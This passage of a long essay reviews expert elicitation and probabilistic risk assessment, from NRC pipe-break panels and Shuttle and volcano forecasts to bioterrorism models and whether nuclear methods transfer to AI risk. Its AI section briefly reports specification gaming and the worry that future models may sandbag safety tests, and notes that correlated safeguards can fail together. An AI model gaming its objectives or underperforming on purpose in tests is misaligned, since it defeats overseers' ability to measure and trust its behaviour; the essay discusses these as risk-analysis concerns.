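Brothers, who reviewed a draft for the NRC, approved of the way the panel had worked. People find it hard to state very small probabilities, so the organisers asked the experts for ratios to a base case, for example that one kind of break was ten times rarer than another. The experts discussed their reasons and could revise their answers. Each had divided the problem differently, so the analysts added up each expert's figures before combining the totals across the panel. This kept each expert's assumptions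 consistent.

The dispute was about the last step, combining the experts' estimates. For some breaks, one expert's estimate differed from the rest by several orders of magnitude and was usually higher. The draft combined the estimates using geometric means. Brothers illustrated the effect with an example in which five experts give estimates close to $10^{-6}$ and a sixth disagrees.

| Sixth expert's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
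|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |

With a sixth estimate of $10^{-4}$, the arithmetic mean is about eight times the geometric mean and well above the other five estimates. When the sixth estimate is low, the arithmetic mean stays closer to the majority than the geometric mean does. Brothers favoured the geometric mean because most of the panel's outliers were high, and because he thought the combined figure should reflect the group, with some allowance for the minority. He added that the lower figure would avoid needless cost if the outlier was an anomaly.

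That assumption is the point in dispute. If the sixth expert has even a 10 percent chance of being right about $10^{-4}$, the expected frequency is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, five times the geometric mean. Closeness to the majority is also not a good reason to choose a rule, because anyone who has seen the answers can pick the rule that stays closest. Brothers makes a better argument when he points out that the panel members were not equally expert on every kind of pipe. But that supports giving a particular person less weight on a particular question, for stated reasons, whether their estimate is low or high.

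The final report, published in 2008, kept the geometric mean. For pressurised-water reactors, its mean frequencies ranged from several per thousand reactor-years for the smallest leaks to a few per hundred million for the rupture of the largest pipes. Arithmetic averaging would have given higher figures, by a wider margin where the experts disagreed more. Brothers conceded that every combining rule is a compromise that requires judgement, and quoted the statistician Robert Winkler, who called an objective rule "an unattainable goal". A regulator can at least calculate the result with both averages and see whether the decision changes.

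### Discussing, then estimating again

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the effects of rank and personality. Each expert answers privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts revise their answers, again in private, and the rounds continue until the answers stabilize or agree. The experts usually never meet, so misunderstandings about the question can survive several rounds. A later version, the probabilistic Delphi method, collects full probability distributions and normally ends by averaging them with equal weights, though *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) proposes a Bayesian calculation for that step.

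The IDEA protocol, which ecologists and statisticians at the University of Melbourne developed, adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** The experts read the question and the background material, and each privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone's answers without names. The group compares reasons and evidence, looks for counterexamples, and clears up differences in how people read the question.
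3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers, with no obligation to move towards the others.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst pools the second answers, commonly with equal weights.

Victoria Hemming and others at Melbourne tested the protocol by asking 76 participants, in eight groups, to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers almost always did better than individuals' answers, and the second round improved on the first. The comparison of rounds does not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again. Part of the gain came from clarifying ambiguous questions, which may be the most dependable benefit of letting experts talk.

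Older evidence gives less support to discussion on its own. A review by Robert Clemen and Winkler, which the NRC quotes, found that mathematical and behavioural methods performed about equally well and that simple averages did quite well. They suggested that the best approach might be to combine the two kinds of method, as IDEA does. The private second estimate seems worth having in any case, because it takes little effort and lets an expert whom the discussion has not persuaded say so without an argument.

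### When agreement means something

Experts sometimes come to agree after discovering that they were answering different questions, or after one of them shares data that the others lacked. The eight European teams that converged on one estimate for a backup feedwater system did so after sharing a fault tree. This removed differences that had nothing to do with the plant, but it also meant that any error in the tree would affect every team's estimate.

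Agreement can also come from tiredness, or from deference to a confident speaker. In the NRC project where people disagreed about the meaning of "common-cause failure", the sponsors who were observing joined in to make sure the panel used the definition their model needed. The clarification was useful, but the experts felt pressured. The NRC now suggests that observers speak only at set times. It also recommends that experts take turns presenting, and that after each presentation the others spend two or three minutes silently writing down where they differ before changing anything.

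Experts sometimes still disagree after careful preparation and discussion. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes an elicitation about how water seeps into the ground around Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Leading experts received material on five competing models a month in advance, asked for more reading, and had training on overconfidence, anchoring and availability. They discussed the models and answered seventeen questions, but still differed sharply on how plausible each model was. Pushing them towards a single answer would have hidden the most useful finding, that the science did not yet support one model over the others.

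When a combined estimate hides disagreement among experts, the people using it lose useful information. If one camp expects a value of 2 and another expects 8, more research may show which is right, and a cautious designer can prepare for 8. Someone who receives only a consensus of 5 has no reason to do either. In one NRC project, reviewers noted that fitting a standard curve to the panel's answers may also have masked disagreement, in cases where the experts held two distinct theories.

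Brothers counters, reasonably, that organisers avoid forced consensus partly because one or two dominant people can sway a group, so it would be odd to choose a formula that lets one or two outliers dominate the average.

### What the NRC now recommends

The 2024 guidance, written for NRC staff in areas that lack their own rules, takes most of its structure from SSHAC. It sets out ten steps, from defining the problem to peer review, with three workshops in the middle. At the first workshop, the panel examines the data and models, and nobody may offer a judgement yet. At the second, panel members give their individual judgements. The integrators then combine the results, and at the third workshop the panel checks whether the combination misrepresents anyone. Reviewers attend throughout so that they can object while changes are still possible.

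The NRC has changed SSHAC's division of labour. Its new guidance calls the experts who supply the judgements "proponents", and they are expected to defend their own figures as well as weigh other people's. The integrators, who combine the judgements, are meant to be impartial. The guidance allows one person to hold several of these roles in small projects, but warns that people find it hard to switch between them completely.

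The NRC also asks staff to explain how they treated outliers and to test whether the dissenting views would change the result. When opinions are too far apart for one distribution to represent them, staff should give analysts each view separately, so that they can run the risk model with each.

The NRC is much less definite about which formula to use, describing the research on arithmetic and geometric pooling without choosing between them. It treats equal weights as the ideal for a balanced panel, but accepts that some panels are unbalanced and that some experts fixate on a small part of the evidence. Its guidance lists as future work whether staff may use unequal weights in these cases and how they would justify them.

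## Expert estimates in spaceflight, volcanology and terrorism analysis

Some fields can check expert estimates against events much sooner than nuclear safety can. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews. Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat repeatedly forecast the behaviour of one volcano and then saw what it did. Terrorism analysis raises a different difficulty because the hazard is a person who makes choices.

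### What managers and engineers said about the Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th mission. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

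Outside analysts had disagreed almost as widely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares two early studies, by Wiggins and by Weatherwax, with NASA's later reconstruction of the risk.

| Source | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
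| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| NASA's reconstruction, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| NASA's reconstruction, last flights | roughly 1 in 100 |
| Flight record, 2 losses in 135 | 1 in 68 |

NASA had a 39 percent chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights by the engineers' estimate, and about a one-in-a-million chance by the managers' estimate.

NASA had data on nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, in which the range safety officer had found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two such boosters, so even the lowest of these rates implied a booster failure about once in 50 flights. The boosters eventually failed once in 270 firings, a lower rate than any of these estimates but still far higher than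 the managers' figure.

NASA officials objected that the record covered unmanned rockets. For a manned vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* records that the agency had analyzed some subsystems quantitatively, but its safety assessments of the whole system were all qualitative. Nobody had calculated the 1 in 100,000 from estimates for separate parts, as the WASH-1400 team had calculated its 1 in 20,000, so critics had no steps to check.

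The estimates for the main engines suggest what incentives may have done. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 reasonable. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and the managers to whom the Marshall engineers reported said 1 in 100,000. The people with the most to lose from an unsafe engine gave the lowest figures. Four estimates can't prove that this was the reason, and the consultant may have been too gloomy, since no engine failure destroyed a shuttle in 135 missions. (At 2 in 100, the chance of that is 7 percent.)

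Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

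### Erosion as evidence of safety

On flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one of these flights, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. Because an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under ordinary load. An engineer would say that the design had failed, even though the bridge was still standing, and would not claim a safety factor of three. NASA also predicted erosion with a formula fitted to scattered data. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unremarkable.

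Analysts who counted accident precursors at nuclear plants treated each partial failure as a reason to raise the estimated risk. NASA officials had the same kind of evidence but lowered their estimates, because they took each flight's return as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

### What 30 years of flights revealed

Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003 because insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing at launch. NASA later had a full probabilistic risk assessment that included lessons from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used that assessment to estimate the actual risk of earlier flights.

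Benjamin and colleagues put the odds of losing the shuttle on its first flight at 1 in 12. A news report on the spaceflight site collectSPACE gave slightly worse odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Those odds imply 2.6 expected losses by the end of the Challenger mission, but only one had occurred. The chance of one loss or none is about 25 percent, so NASA may have been a little lucky, or an analysis made after two accidents may give their causes too much weight.

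Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. In the late 1990s NASA changed how it applied the foam, to comply with a workplace-safety directive against Freon, and the extra debris raised the risk by about 80 percent. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. Successful flights did little to reduce the risk, and engineers who had only a count of them could not have seen the increase in the late 1990s.

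Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a thorough PRA would have shown before Challenger, given the knowledge of the time. They removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model and found that the true risk was about five times what such a study would have predicted. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the study would have given about 1 in 50. That is a serious underestimate, but still twice the engineers' figure and 2,000 times the managers'. Unknown hazards therefore explain very little of the managers' error.

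Other new machines show the same gap. In the first years of the Atlas rocket, total risk was about three times the known risk, and for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family it was about ten times. Delta had almost no gap because its designers had started from the Thor rocket, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Across these programmes, the chance of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights, as each failure exposed a fault that engineers could fix.

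Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true reactor risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the WASH-1400 figure, and attribute the gap to hazards that analysts had missed or underestimated. That explanation is doubtful for Three Mile Island, since WASH-1400 had ranked that type of accident high. An analyst with a careful estimate for a new technology would do well to multiply it by roughly 3 to 10, though all the cases behind that range are machines whose faults stay fixed once found.

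### Seventeen years of forecasts on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began to erupt in July 1995. In *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, Wadge, Voight and colleagues date five phases of dome-building between November 1995 and February 2010. A collapsing lava dome can send a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and rock, towards the coast. One flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone in June 1997. The eruption destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000.

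Scientists met in Antigua that December and began what the Montserrat Volcano Observatory calls the first full assessment of the risks. A panel updated it whenever the volcano's activity changed significantly, and from 2003 a committee appointed by the British government did so about every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the procedure, which stayed the same from 1997 so that officials could compare successive assessments.

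The experts reviewed the monitoring data, the history of similar volcanoes and computer models of the flows. They then estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, such as an explosion or a large dome collapse, usually over the next 12 months. Analysts used Cooke's classical model to weight the experts by their scores on calibration questions. A simulation drew thousands of possible outcomes from the combined distributions and used census data to count the people each one would kill.

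The committee published the results in two main forms. One was a curve showing the probability of at least a given number of deaths, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend. The other was the chance that a person in a particular zone would die in the next year, which the committee compared with everyday hazards and dangerous jobs. The island's authorities liked the comparison. Each estimate expired after any significant event at the volcano, because the conditions had changed and the experts had to make a new judgment.

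Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the forecasts with what happened, using the Brier skill score, which weather forecasters use to compare a forecast's squared error with a baseline's. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 83 percent beat an "uninformed" forecast. No hazard surprised the scientists, and none exceeded the size or intensity of their scenarios.

This is better evidence than any nuclear panel can offer, but the test may have been easy. If the uninformed baseline was a 50 percent chance, an expert who gave a 40 percent chance to an explosion that did not happen would have beaten it. About 13 of the 75 forecasts did no better than the baseline. 110 forecasts are also too few to show whether events given a 1 percent chance happen 1 percent of the time, and accuracy at such low probabilities matters most for a disaster that could kill hundreds.

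It is harder to tell how the committee's estimates affected decisions. The main decision was where to draw the boundary of the closed area. In May 2003, for example, the committee calculated how much evacuating a larger area would reduce the chance of mass casualties. But the observatory gave the day-to-day advice and recommended changes in the hazard level, and the authorities never formally told the committee why they moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge concede that few if any decisions can be directly linked to specific advice, although most were consistent with it. No one on the island had set a tolerable level of risk.

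Several later flows travelled far enough towards populated areas that they could easily have hurt people if officials had not restricted access. The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and 2014, when the period covered by Aspinall and Wadge ends. The restrictions saved lives but did not affect the volcano, so a 10 percent chance of a dome collapse was still 10 percent after the authorities acted on it.

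### Event trees for deliberate attacks

A terrorist may react to an evacuation or a new guard post. Lewis's panel set this problem aside in 1978 by treating reactor sabotage separately from accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government applied the nuclear method to terrorism despite this problem. A presidential directive of April 2004 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, and the department completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to an interim review by the National Research Council.

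*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism. The assessment used an event tree that ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choices of target and agent, to the consequences. Dozens of specialists supplied probabilities for the branches, including the attackers' choices, and separate models estimated the casualties. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, and the department meant to use the ranking in deciding what to spend on defence.

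The five writers had served on the committee that reviewed the assessment for the National Research Council. The committee's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk. It objected mainly that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if they were estimating the chance of an earthquake or a pump failure.

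Parnell and colleagues illustrate the complaint with the 11 September attacks. In their example, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of planes, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This isn't a fair test of event trees, because any detailed scenario has a small probability, and an analyst using a tree correctly adds up all the scenarios before judging the total. Their sounder point is that attackers look for the plan that works best against the defences they see, so the branches of the tree depend on what the defender does.

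The department replied that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", in the words of the Department of Homeland Security's public notice.

### Two targets

Barry Ezell and four co-authors challenged the committee's conclusion in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on current knowledge, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between an attack and a natural or engineered hazard (quoted in Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). They multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences, and considered the result a useful first indicator of risk. They also considered the intelligence agencies one of the best sources on terrorists, though an incomplete one.

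They had a point, since people put sensible probabilities on one another's choices all the time. The trouble starts when the defender acts on the number. Suppose experts correctly judge that an attacker will choose site A with probability 0.9 and site B with probability 0.1. An attack would succeed with probability 0.6 at A or 0.5 at B, and would do the same harm at either. The chance of a successful attack is

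$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.59.$$

The defender has enough guards to cut the chance of a successful attack at one site to 0.1. If the attack probabilities stay fixed, guarding A reduces the total risk to 0.14. But an attacker who sees the guards goes to B and succeeds with probability 0.5, so the guards lower the risk by 0.09 rather than the predicted 0.45. If the defender could instead divide the guards so that an attack on either site succeeds with probability 0.3, the risk would be 0.3 wherever the attacker went. Under fixed attack probabilities, that plan would look worse than guarding only A, because 0.3 is higher than 0.14.

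An estimate can also change the attack directly if the attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. That leaves the third, so the experts' ranking turns out to be wrong. Another attacker might carry out whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would be as accurate as the experts'.

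Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, both sides believe that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. Since the attacker wants only to succeed, B seems the obvious target to attack and therefore to defend.

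But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the attacker can investigate both, and prefers A when both would work, the probabilities change again. With Brown and Cox's numbers, the expected deaths are:

| What the attacker can find out | Only B defended | Both partly defended |
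|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last case there is also a 28 percent chance that the attacker learns that neither plan would work and gives up. Brown and Cox infer that a defender can sometimes reduce the threat by publishing credible information about its defences. This kind of deterrence has no counterpart in reactor safety, because a pump does not choose whether to fail.

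Historical data can mislead in the same way. In another of their invented cases, attackers know that they have nearly always sent their best people on attacks of type A. Skilled attackers succeed 50 percent of the time at A and 91 percent at type B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5 percent of the time at A and 10 percent at B. An analyst who sees only the overall success rates of past attacks, 46 percent for A and 11 percent for B, would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushes attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

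Ezell answered in a letter that toy examples do not show that other methods would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack. Both of their points are correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the mistake matters. In the two-target example, concentrating on B is still right if the attacker's research could shift the odds only a little.

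Analysts can also allow for an attacker's possible discoveries without knowing what they would be, as the table does. Brown and Cox attribute the fault to probabilities that leave out how the attacker decides, not to expert judgement as such. The remaining disagreement is about whether experts can predict such decisions at all. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 research to claim that expert forecasts of what nations and leaders will do are slightly worse than random guesses. The best forecasters in later tournaments did much better on political questions, but there have been too few biological attacks for anyone to get the same practice at forecasting them.

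### Remedies and what they cost

The National Research Council's committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attacker's choice instead of relying on experts to estimate its probability. One is a decision tree in which both sides make choices and everything else is random. Another has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging response, and the defender limits the harm with whatever is available. The last is a game in which the consequences vary at random. In the example of sites A and B, any of them would predict an attack on B once the guards were at A.

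These models still need experts to judge how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do. They also need an assumption about what the attacker wants and knows. A model in which the attacker always finds the best plan gives every other plan a probability of zero, but real attackers may be badly informed, short of money or attached to a particular kind of target. Parnell and colleagues suggested comparing several credible models, which would at least show how much the results depend on these assumptions.

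Analysts can instead keep the elicitation and make the questions conditional, asking how likely an attack on B is if the defender guards A and the attacker can see this, and then doing the same for each alternative. Conditional questions suit the way experts think about adversaries, and would also suit models of AI misuse. But the number of questions grows quickly, since ten possible defences, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. The experts would also be guessing about situations that nobody has recorded.

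Brown and Cox prefer to rank defences by how well they perform across a range of attack probabilities. Their rule, robust optimisation, is to choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the two-target table that means defending both, which gives a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000. But if the attacker can find out nothing (the first row), defending both doubles the expected deaths. The ranking also depends on which cases the analyst includes, and a single case can decide it if it is extreme enough.

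For power grids and similar networks, they would have planners ask how the whole system would cope with severe damage, whatever the cause, and spend money where it most improves recovery. Much of that spending would also help after a storm. But a government can't use a ranking of defences to decide how much to spend on terrorism and how much on floods. For that it still needs some estimate of how likely an attack is.

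## Whether the nuclear precedent applies to AI

AI misuse involves adversaries who adapt, as terrorism does, and a technology that changes faster than reactors or rockets ever did. Some researchers still want to estimate its risks much as Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of a core melt. They argue from the nuclear case roughly as follows:

1. WASH-1400's numbers were poor, and the NRC withdrew its support for part of the study.
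2. Producing the numbers still made hidden assumptions explicit, revealed neglected risks and eventually let regulators set numerical limits.
3. Decades of criticism and revision turned a flawed first attempt into a dependable method.
4. AI risk management today resembles nuclear safety before 1975, because it relies on qualitative judgements about what is dangerous.
5. Researchers should therefore quantify AI risk now, use expert judgement where data are missing, and expect to revise the results.

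The historical claims are mostly right. The estimate for core melts was poor, but the estimates of component failure rates were much better. The study made its assumptions explicit, though reviewers struggled to find them. Revision improved the method, but over the same decades the NRC also collected failure reports and ordered changes to the plants.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how closely AI today resembles nuclear power in 1975. The two look alike in how people manage the risk. Until 1966, reviewers relied on the containment building without asking how likely it was to fail. AI companies now promise to act when a model provides, for example, "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this phrase is too vague to enforce consistently. The paper draws on a workshop of 22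 experts and takes WASH-1400 as an inspiration.

But nuclear analysts could improve their early estimates because they had a machine whose design changed little, records of its parts, and a steady supply of failures. Without these, AI analysts who start with a poor estimate might not be able to improve it.

Jonah Sinick doubted the comparison before anyone used it this way. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, he gave three reasons: many people were already worried about reactor accidents, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a great many small predictions rather than a few striking ones. Sinick was asking whether anyone can know in advance what to do about AI, and he was right that WASH-1400 is weak evidence on that question. His reasons are weaker objections to borrowing the study's method. Many people now worry about AI too, and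 a PRA is supposed to produce many small estimates that others can check. His point about specialisation still holds, because the team's knowledge of pumps and valves doesn't help with AI.

### Listing what can go wrong

Rasmussen's team could work backwards from a single event, the melting of a reactor's fuel, because a reactor was unlikely to harm the public on a large scale without it. General-purpose AI has no such event. Jackson and colleagues consider this difference crucial, because engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails but can't do the same for an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

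*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Chloé Touzet and colleagues, adds that AI models can find ways around safety rules. In "specification gaming", for example, a system meets its objective as written but in a way its designers did not intend, so even a carefully drawn boundary may fail.

However, the reactor list was never complete either. The WASH-1400 team set aside most accident paths, judged that fires mattered little and left out accidents involving several reactors at once. AI analysts can also choose one harm and work backwards from it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An analyst could ask how an AI model might help someone do that much damage with a cyberattack. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment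 for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to reduce omissions by tracing paths both forwards from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and backwards from the harms.

Estimating the risk from a few chosen scenarios is good enough for comparing routes to harm. It is much less useful for showing that a system is safe, because the sum of those estimates is only a lower bound on the total risk, as workshop participants recognised. A regulator who wants to know whether the risk is below some limit needs an upper bound.

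### Steps in place of components

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a modern AI model. Its developers do not assemble it from parts with known functions, and researchers who study its internal workings have not yet found a way to divide it into such parts.

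Models of AI misuse partly avoid the problem by dividing the attack, rather than the AI, into steps, such as getting into a company's network. Modelers then estimate how much AI help raises the chance of success at each step. WASH-1400 treated human error in a similar way, with little data. Experiments can provide some of the missing numbers. In an uplift study, novices attempt a task with access to an AI model, and researchers measure how much it helps them. The result can check one step of a risk model, much as a bench test checks a valve.

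Records of cyberattacks outside the laboratory are sparse. Touzet and colleagues note that many organisations do not publish data on breaches and that attackers do not report their attempts. Jackson and colleagues add that common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, analysts will find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it.

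Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each risk within a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and to write down their evidence and assumptions. A band conveys the assessors' uncertainty better than a precise figure, but the uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts give the probability of each a 90 percent range whose top is ten times its bottom. The 90 percent range for the whole attack spans a factor of about 50 if their errors are independent and lognormal, and 1,000 if the errors are perfectly correlated. WASH-1400's published range for a core melt spanned a factor of 25, and reviewers thought that was too narrow.

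### Systems that change between estimates

WASH-1400 took three years, and the two plants it studied were still recognisably the same at the end. AI developers often replace their leading models within months. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Developers retrain and adjust their models, and an advanced system might alter itself.

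Experts can estimate the risk from a hazard that changes. The volcanologists on Montserrat replaced their estimates after any significant event, and most of their forecasts beat the baseline. The workshop participants likewise wanted new estimates for AI whenever a developer releases a much more capable model, someone documents a new kind of attack, or evidence overturns a central assumption. If analysts record the evidence behind each estimate, they can revise only the affected ones. But some participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

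The volcanologists could also learn from their mistakes because they watched the same volcano for 17 years. Suppose experts predict that 2 percent of a certain kind of AI-assisted attack will succeed, and a year later 10 percent do. The experts may have been wrong by a factor of five, or newer models may have made the attacks more effective. Nobody can tell which unless someone keeps testing the old model under the old conditions. This uncertainty threatens the argument from precedent more than a poor first estimate does, because the argument relies on revision to correct early errors.

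### Safeguards that fail together

AI developers use several layers of protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and what comes out, and monitor how people use it. If three layers each stop 90 percent of attempts, and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if a trick that beats the first layer has an even chance of beating each of the others, the proportion is

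$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025,$$

or one in 40.

Independence is just as doubtful for the steps of an attack. Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. Most current AI risk models assume independence anyway, partly because estimating the correlations takes so much work. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 10 in a risk model with five uncertain quantities to 45 in one with ten.

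The nuclear analysts of 1975 had the same problem and handled it badly, as their control-rod calculation showed. AI developers have one clear advantage over them, which is that a developer can attack all its safeguards at once, thousands of times, and count how often they all fail. The nuclear analysts could not melt reactor cores to find out whether the backup systems failed together. However, the results of AI tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Touzet and colleagues warn that future models may deliberately underperform in tests, which is called sandbagging. This difficulty does not arise when testing reactor valves.

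### Operating experience and the power to demand it

US reactors had only a short operating record in 1975, but analysts could measure it in reactor-years. They have no agreed unit of exposure for AI systems, even though people have used these systems an enormous number of times. Analysts can learn little about the risk from a conversation about pathogens by studying millions of conversations about recipes.

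A deeper difficulty, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that analysts cannot test a model of catastrophic risk against catastrophes that have not happened and that the model is meant to help prevent. WASH-1400 had the same difficulty. The important difference between nuclear power and AI is that the NRC can legally require every plant to report its failures, and so can learn from events far less severe than a core melt.

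In the industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, national regulators often require companies to model their risks, and international bodies set the standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model risks using "state of the art" methods but does not define them, as Jackson and colleagues complain. Legislators can remove this difference between AI and those industries, but not most of the others.

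### Fixed rules alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimates of probability with pass-or-fail requirements. A reactor's designers must show that its safety systems can handle a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a large pipe break, without calculating how likely each one is. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify, so it does not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification.

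Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of safety analysis, and that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. The survey does not support a standard of zero, because a reactor that passes every required test can still melt down. But it does show that the precedent is weaker for AI, because nuclear regulators added probabilities to a system of fixed rules, which limited the damage a bad estimate could do. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees, because they train their models rather than design the internal workings, and nobody can list every accident a model would have to survive. A regulator who relied on estimates alone would have no such protection if they were wrong.

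The submarine example also offers some support for estimating AI risk. Engineers who assess submarines use probabilities for new technology with no track record, such as the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries. They use the results to improve the design, but certification still depends on verifiable evidence.

### How reactor precursors work

Studying accident precursors is probably the part of nuclear practice that would carry over best to AI, because it lets analysts learn from failures without waiting for a disaster. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. The law requires plant operators to report certain events. A national laboratory screens the reports against a list of warning signs, such as the failure of an emergency generator, and discards about 85 percent of them.

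NRC analysts examine the rest. When an event needs a detailed calculation, they estimate the chance of core damage it created, as Minarick and Kukielka did, but with a risk model of that particular plant. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The analysts include equipment that was out of service for routine maintenance, even if nobody did anything wrong.

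In 2024 operators filed 165 reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The first screening removed 141, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about an event the operator had not reported. In one of the rejected reports, a worker at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve in a cooling system while its backup was out for maintenance. Someone reopened the valve four minutes later.

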